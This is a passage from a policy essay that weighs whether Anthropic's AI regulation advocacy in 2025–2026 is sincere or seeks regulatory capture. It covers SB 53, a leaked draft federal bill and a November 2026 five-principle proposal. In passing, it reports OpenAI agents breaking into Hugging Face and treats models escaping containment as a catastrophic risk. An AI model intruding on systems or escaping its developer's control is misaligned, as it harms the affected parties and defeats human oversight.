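SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, but the June 2026 proposals go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse a release if the model fails to meet high safety standards.

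Anthropic's framework is closer to inspection than to a queue. An evaluator would regularly review the developer's latest risk report, and an agency could act if the developer skipped a required step or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency could act only by suing. A queue could still form, because Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet, and a newcomer might find the few qualified evaluators busy with Anthropic and OpenAI.

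In the same essay, Amodei described the waste that critics fear. He wrote that under a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can end up taking 95% of a company's compliance effort. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary policy and gave it as a reason for asking only for transparency laws until 2026. Anthropic can afford that kind of waste more easily than a smaller developer can.

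The proposal that looks least like capture came on 30 November 2026, in a second essay about slowing frontier AI development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the essay's five principles, which would apply to developers at or near the frontier. One is a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. If open models are four months behind and the leaders stood still during the wait, open models could close half to three quarters of the gap. The leaders would carry on with other research, so the real effect would be smaller, and a follower that caught up would face the same wait. Even so, a company trying to hold back the developers behind it would not choose this rule.

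A safety-branded developer might support a rule to slow its peers. The same delay for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would tend to preserve their current order, which suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow.

Sacks proposed his own test on 13 September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for the government, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months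 apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

By Sacks's test, the delay counts against capture, but it is poor evidence of altruism. Sacks had already given a commercial reason to slow down, which is that a damaging cyberattack by a company's own model would expose it to huge lawsuits. Anthropic also plans to try only a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, much shorter than the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) noted. A developer seeking capture would do this because it gains nothing by slowing down alone, but so would a sincere developer that feared a less careful rival would overtake it.

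In the same post, Sacks accused the two companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", but Anthropic's June framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. InfoCom reports that Amodei repeated the point in November. A company that backed regulation to shield itself would usually ask for protection from lawsuits in return, so this is some of the better evidence against the capture explanation.

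The critics have a stronger point about who would do the evaluating. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei has named as a suitable evaluator. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and Amodei's brother-in-law, now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These payments give Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic's framework recommends disclosure of conflicts of interest, random assignment of evaluators and pooled funding, but its arrangement with Accenture falls short of the recommendation on pooled funding.

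Stigler's theory covers how a law is administered as much as who asked for it. Even if Anthropic is sincere, it could end up with friendly regulators, because the people who understand frontier models tend to have worked with the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complained that the November essay spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. The June framework does limit officials, including through court review and equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, but these limits do more to restrain an agency that is too strict than to correct one that is too lenient toward the companies it knows.

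### Open-weight models

The capture argument is strongest on open weights, where Anthropic's refusal to sign the July letter matched its commercial interest. Wilcox (2026), an opinion writer, calls open models the company's "worst nightmare". Amodei's stated position is milder. He says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", with testing as they approach the frontier.

The June framework sets the same duties for open and closed models, but they would burden open ones more. Risk assessments would consider a model's safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, and people who download an open model can remove its safeguards. An open and a closed model with the same abilities could therefore get different verdicts. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model it had already released. Anthropic can do that at short notice,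 as it did with Fable 5 in June, but the developer of an open model can't.

The size thresholds limit the damage by exempting small open-weight developers, but they would still cover large ones such as Meta, which Townhall calls the most exposed competitor. In this respect, Anthropic's proposal does burden some rivals more than it burdens Anthropic.

That still leaves Anthropic's motive open, as it did with the letter. Someone who fears misuse and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can agree about what the rule would do and disagree only about why Anthropic wants it.

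### What each type of developer stands to gain

Under the decision rule, a developer backs a law only if qV + R exceeds the political cost, C. As in the earlier invented example, backing a law raises its chance of passing by five percentage points (q) and gives any developer a reputational benefit worth $20 million (R). The table adds a capture-seeking developer, for which the law is worth $3 billion (V).

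| Developer | Value of the law to it | Expected gain from the law | Total with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-building | Nothing | Nothing | $20 million |
| Sincere | $1 billion | $50 million | $70 million |
| Capture-seeking | $3 billion | $150 million | $170 million |

At a political cost of $100 million, only the capture-seeking developer still backs the law. Raising the cost doesn't always single out the most principled developer, because the last to drop its support is the one that wants the law most, whatever its reason. A cost of $1 billion would deter the capture-seeking developer too, unless the law were worth about $20 billion to it.

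A developer seeking regulatory capture can't value a law at more than the profit the law would bring, which outsiders can try to estimate. No such limit applies to a sincere developer. If it believed that the law would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the law would be worth $10 billion to it.

Anthropic probably stood to profit little from SB 53. If the act cost each of five rivals an extra $10 million a year and half of that became profit for Anthropic, the law would be worth $250 million to Anthropic over ten years, and raising its chance of passing by five percentage points would be worth $12.5 million. A fairly modest political cost should have deterred a developer that wanted the law only for this profit. But the attacks over state regulation caused no known loss of money, so the calculation shows that the profit motive was weak, not that Anthropic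 lost more than it stood to gain.

A federal law that could block rivals' models might be worth far more. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. A law that raised that value by 0.2% would be worth $3 billion, and one that raised it by 1.3% would be worth about $20 billion. In September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, a law would have had to raise its value by 11% to be worth $20 billion. The same political cost is therefore weaker evidence against capture as the company grows, and a $1 billion loss that would have been hard to explain by capture in 2025 would be easier to explain that way now.

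Even a small political cost can show that a developer cares whether a law passes, because it would deter a company that only wants to look responsible. To rule out self-interest, the loss has to be larger than anything the company could hope to earn from the law, and none of the costs that clearly came from Anthropic's support for regulation is that large.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

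The best evidence would come from changing who pays for a law without changing its safety benefit. Suppose ten developers each need a $5 million evaluation. A legislature could make each developer pay for its own, or it could collect the $50 million total from all of them in proportion to revenue. If Anthropic had 40% of the revenue, its bill would rise from $5 million to $20 million, while its smallest rivals would pay almost nothing. The safety benefit would be the same, so a sincere developer should still support the law, while one that had hoped to burden its rivals should lose interest or ask for amendments. Anthropic's framework goes some way in this direction by proposing penalties that rise with global revenue, though a company pays those only if it breaks the rules.

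Changing the exemptions is a less clear test because some exemptions affect safety. If a bill exempted all open-weight models, a sincere developer and a capture-seeking one could both object that it left out the most dangerous releases. A more revealing test would exempt open models only after an evaluator found that they lacked dangerous capabilities even with their safeguards removed. A developer whose only concern was misuse would have little reason to oppose that exemption. Raising the revenue cutoff for companies well behind the frontier is a similar test, and Anthropic passed a weak version of it with SB 53.

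Public endorsements are also the part of a company's lobbying that it most wants people to see. Researchers learned why Philip Morris wanted regulation only after lawsuits exposed its internal papers, and Anthropic's internal papers are unlikely to become public while Congress is still deciding. A legislator's aide can get some of the same information sooner by asking the company for every amendment it has requested and asking the bill's sponsor and opponents whether the list is complete.

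## Checking whether the position held under pressure

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it knew what the political consequences would be, so its later conduct is better evidence of how much it wants binding law. A company that only wanted credit for sounding responsible could have gone quiet after Sacks's attack in October 2025 or the blacklisting in February 2026 without withdrawing anything, and few outsiders would have noticed.

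The political risk of its position also changed during the period, and asking for strict rules was safer in November 2026 than in March. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By the autumn the pressure was easing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI policy in his newsletter thezvi, noted that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it put into the midterm elections. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*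 (2026).

The table compares each act with Anthropic's 2025 position in favour of binding transparency rules for the largest developers.

| When | What Anthropic did | Compared with 2025 | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Stressed its agreement with Trump while defending SB 53 | Unchanged, in a softer tone | High |
| February 2026 | Dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards | Softer, on its own conduct | High |
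| 2026 campaign | Gave money to Public First Action | Firmer | High |
| June 2026 | Asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block models | Firmer | High |
| 12 September 2026 | Called for the industry to slow down | Firmer | High |
| 29 September 2026 | Signed the voluntary White House accord | Unchanged | Easing |
| September to October 2026 | Circulated a draft federal bill | Softer on state law, firmer on testing | Easing |
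| 26 October 2026 | Told investors that its advocacy would continue | Unchanged | Easing |
| 30 November 2026 | Proposed five principles for legislation | Firmer | Lower |

A developer that softens its stance may be retreating, bargaining or changing its mind. If it is retreating to escape punishment, its concessions should suit whoever is punishing it. If it is bargaining to get a law passed, its concessions should suit the legislators whose votes it lacks, and it should ask for more once it no longer needs those votes. If it has changed its mind, it should be able to give reasons and should hold the new view even when it is inconvenient.

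### The friendly tone, the pause pledge and the accord

Amodei's October 2025 statement was conciliatory, but he gave up no policy in it. Anthropic kept defending state laws after the administration moved against them, which suggests the tone was not the start of a retreat. Six months after the executive order, it still held that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate" (quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*). The tone was probably a bargaining tactic or courtesy toward a government that bought its products.

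Anthropic loosened its safety policy when it dropped its pause pledge. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a promise to plan for a pause in training and to manage its finances so it could afford one. Critics say this promise disappeared from a later version without announcement. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge not to continue development without adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

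Political pressure is an unlikely explanation, because no official is known to have asked Anthropic to weaken the pledge, and its chief scientist blamed competition. That leaves either a commercial retreat or a change of view about whether one company's restraint achieves anything. The two are hard to tell apart, because a company that would rather not restrain itself would find it convenient to believe that restraint is pointless. The best test is whether Anthropic will hold back alone. Its November delay of its next model suggests it is still somewhat willing to, but six weeks is a short time and only Anthropic decides when the delay ends.

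The change has a mixed effect on the credibility of the company's support for regulation. A company that admits it can't hold back alone has a better reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but it has also shown why legislators shouldn't accept its promises instead of a rule.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies that had fought state laws signed as readily as Anthropic, which had backed one, so a signature is almost no evidence of what any of them wants from Congress.

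Anthropic's position held after it signed the accord, because Amodei did not treat the accord as a substitute for a statute. According to InfoCom, he welcomed it in November but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

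### Where Anthropic asked for more

In 2025 Anthropic asked only for transparency. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in his essay he proposed having qualified outsiders run the tests and giving the government power to block or reverse releases.

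Axios published its story on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to take its newest models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had therefore asked for a power to stop models just before the government used a rough equivalent on its own. It did not publicly withdraw the request, though the bill it drafted privately that autumn would have heavily qualified that power.

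In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He noted that Anthropic had long advocated regulation even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, joint management of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety alongside export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The plan was clearly not going to win favour with Trump, who dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".

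Anthropic also gave money, reportedly $20 million, to Public First Action, part of the Anthropic-backed network that opposed Leading the Future in the 2026 elections. The amount, the date and the size of any later gift are unconfirmed here, but can be checked against Anthropic's own announcement or election filings.

A political donation is harder to fake than an endorsement, because the donor can't recover the money and the people it helps will write laws whether or not the donor approves. For example, Public First's money apparently supported Alex Bores, who attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October as insufficient. But a developer trying to shape regulation for its own benefit would donate too, as the backers of Leading the Future did for the opposite cause. Anthropic's donation is therefore good evidence that it wanted AI laws to pass, but weak evidence of its motives.

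Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had backed political groups and expected to continue, Stanciuc reported. Many companies in its position would have promised investors less political activity. The statement also slightly commits Anthropic to continuing, since shareholders have been told and legislators can complain if it stops.

### The draft bill leaked in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Anthropic wrote the draft for lawmakers rather than the public, so it is the best available evidence of what the company asks for in private.

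Under the draft, the largest developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, run a security programme and submit to independent evaluators. A spokesperson told AFP that it gave the government the ability "to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The conditions on that ability caused most of the trouble:

- The Commerce Department could not stop a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.
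- The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and arise from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.
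- No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Those rules make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Hashim lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would displace. The draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That month, eight states suing OpenAI were asking for a court order to halt further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

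Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The bill would also have overridden state rules on the same three subjects. But it required evaluators to be licensed, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves, and it gave officials much more power to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told followers that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than under existing law, because state courts could no longer issue them and federal courts would have to apply a very high standard.

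In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected to the draft's timing as much as its content. Congress was about to enter the short session between the election and January, the last chance to override state laws while Republicans controlled both houses. He concluded that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. He wrote this before reading the full bill, relying on people who had, but he did not soften his view after Anthropic replied.

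Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was milder, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested that a company that took safety seriously might weaken emergency powers because they are the easiest for a president to abuse against a developer he dislikes.

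Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms:

| Criticism | Cimino's reply | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Anthropic wants it only in exchange for a very strong federal standard; the wording was "not precise enough" and would change | The draft was not a very strong standard |
| Blocking models | A court should act quickly, but the power needs protection against abuse | With risks this large, officials should stop the model first and argue afterwards |
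| Thresholds | They came from California law and may need another look | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without reaching them |
| Events since June | The draft lets a court halt internal use and requires reports when a model breaks out of containment | Halting internal use is a big improvement, but the draft as a whole is weaker than the FRONTIER Act |

Cimino is right that the draft's thresholds match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the comparison is incomplete. SB 53 uses them to determine what a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to determine when a court may act and also requires the danger to be imminent. The same numbers are much more restrictive as a condition for court action.

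Cimino also said that the draft put Anthropic's June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted in law. He said some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Bargaining for their votes explains part of the draft. The FRONTIER Act then contained similar preemption, so on those three subjects Anthropic was asking for roughly what a bipartisan pair of sponsors already thought they needed.

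Bargaining doesn't explain the parts that were weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, a Republican, had sponsored a bill with licensed evaluators, strong emergency powers and no ban on state suspensions, so those concessions were not obviously needed to win Republican support. Retreat under pressure doesn't explain the weaker parts well either. The White House wanted to override state laws, but requiring officials to ask a judge would have restrained the same administration that had punished Anthropic.

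A change of view better explains Anthropic's position on the federal powers. After the designation and the June restrictions, Anthropic had good reason to fear an official who could stop a model at will. But if it distrusted only the executive branch, it would have moved the power to courts and left the states alone, because state judges don't answer to Trump. Unless the ban on state suspensions was a drafting mistake, it looks more like Anthropic protecting itself from being stopped by anyone.

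The promised revision of the preemption clause should show whether the original wording was a mistake. Cimino said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". That phrase covers a developer's ability to switch a model off, but not a state court's power to order it to do so. If the revised text leaves state courts free to issue such orders, the claim that the wording was a mistake becomes credible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promise to rewrite the clause but did not mention a new version.

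### The older complaint about SB 1047

The leak revived an accusation safety advocates had made for two years, that Anthropic weakens bills before praising them. Their main example is SB 1047, because Anthropic's letters about it are public. In July 2024 the company asked California to drop or narrow many of the bill's stronger parts, including the duty on cloud providers to check their customers. Critics point out that this duty mattered little to Anthropic but a lot to Amazon, its investor and cloud supplier.

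By the critics' count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three and refused one, yet the company never formally supported the final bill. Its July letter had "support if amended" in the subject line. The subject line of its August letter to the governor did not state support, so his staff would not have filed it as a support letter. Amodei described the final bill as halfway to Anthropic's version, which seems to understate how far the legislature met the company's requests, although the count treats all requests as equally important.

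Some advocates say that Anthropic tried to kill the bill. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, said that Anthropic's amendments would have sent the bill back through more committees, each of which could have stopped it, and called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the existing bill "could blunt America's competitive edge in AI development", and that the company wanted to focus it on frontier safety and make it more adaptable. The letters support the charge that Anthropic weakened the bill, but they don't show that it intended to kill it. The claims that Anthropic opposed the bill more strongly in private come from unnamed people.

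A smaller version of the same dispute arose in New York in 2025. Clark warned that the RAISE Act could threaten smaller companies by imposing multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The bill's defenders replied, correctly, that it would cover only a handful of very large developers. Clark's warning resembled arguments that Anthropic's opponents used against SB 53.

Anthropic has twice asked for stronger regulation in general terms than it accepted in a bill. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits during training and require models to meet standards before release. A year later, when California proposed a bill with enforceable standards, Anthropic asked for something lighter. In June 2026, Amodei again asked for mandatory tests and a power to block models, but by September the company was circulating text that would have made that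 power hard to use.

There is an innocent explanation for Anthropic's conduct in 2024. The company wrote that it had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. One would expect a genuine change of view to come from experience like this, and Amodei gave the same reason again in 2026. But it doesn't explain the October draft, which came after he had said that transparency was no longer sufficient.

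### The proposal of 30 November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for federal legislation:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
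3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law could stop the training or use of models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress on safety and security.

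He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. He also wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

| Question | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May states go further? | Yes, unless Congress matches or exceeds the framework's strongest measures | No, on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and suspending models | Yes, in most areas |
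| Who evaluates models? | Independent evaluators, preferably with random assignment and pooled funding | Evaluators who certify themselves and may take payment from the developer | Agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators |
| Who can stop a model? | A government agency, under one option only by suing | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, if a model fails its tests or safety falls behind |

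The essay reverses the October draft's positions on state law and licences. But it came eleven days after Trahan announced that her bill would let more protective state laws survive, and after the election made such a change much more likely to pass. The timing is equally consistent with a company that no longer needed to offer preemption in bargaining and with one that was following the political majority. The word "most" also leaves room for some preemption, so the essay doesn't settle which state powers Anthropic would give up.

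Anthropic backed the proposal by delaying the initial training of its next model. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve security, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to work on safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. The delay sets Anthropic back whether or not Congress acts. But its shares rose by about 8 or 9 per cent that day, so the announcement may not have been the sacrifice its critics demanded.

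Those critics were not satisfied. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", though it judged Amodei's plan more detailed and explicit than those of other large companies. Amodei had ruled out a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz supported the floor for state law but doubted that risk reports would constrain anyone who wanted to game them. He noted that Anthropic itself had written one compliance document for SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy as its real one. He also thought developers were giving embedded evaluators less than the full access they had promised.

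The November essay can't fully restore an observer's confidence in the developer's sincerity after the October draft, because an insincere developer also had good reasons to write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thought 60 of 100 such developers were sincere, and that 40% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones would privately circulate a bill like the October draft. Then 24 sincere and 28 insincere developers would do it, and the chance that a developer who did so is sincere falls from 60% to 46%. If 90% of those sincere developers and 60% of the insincere ones would ask for much stronger rules after the backlash and the election, a developer's doing so raises that chance only to 56%.

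The next legislative text Anthropic proposes or endorses will be better evidence of its position than its next essay. It could publish a revised draft that includes licensed evaluators, leaves state courts free to suspend models and gives the Commerce Department power to write rules. It could also endorse Trahan's revised bill while the bill's passage is still in doubt. If the October draft reflected bargaining for Republican support, either step should be easy now that Republicans are losing their majority. A company protecting itself would keep praising strong rules in general while saying that each actual bill needed amendments.
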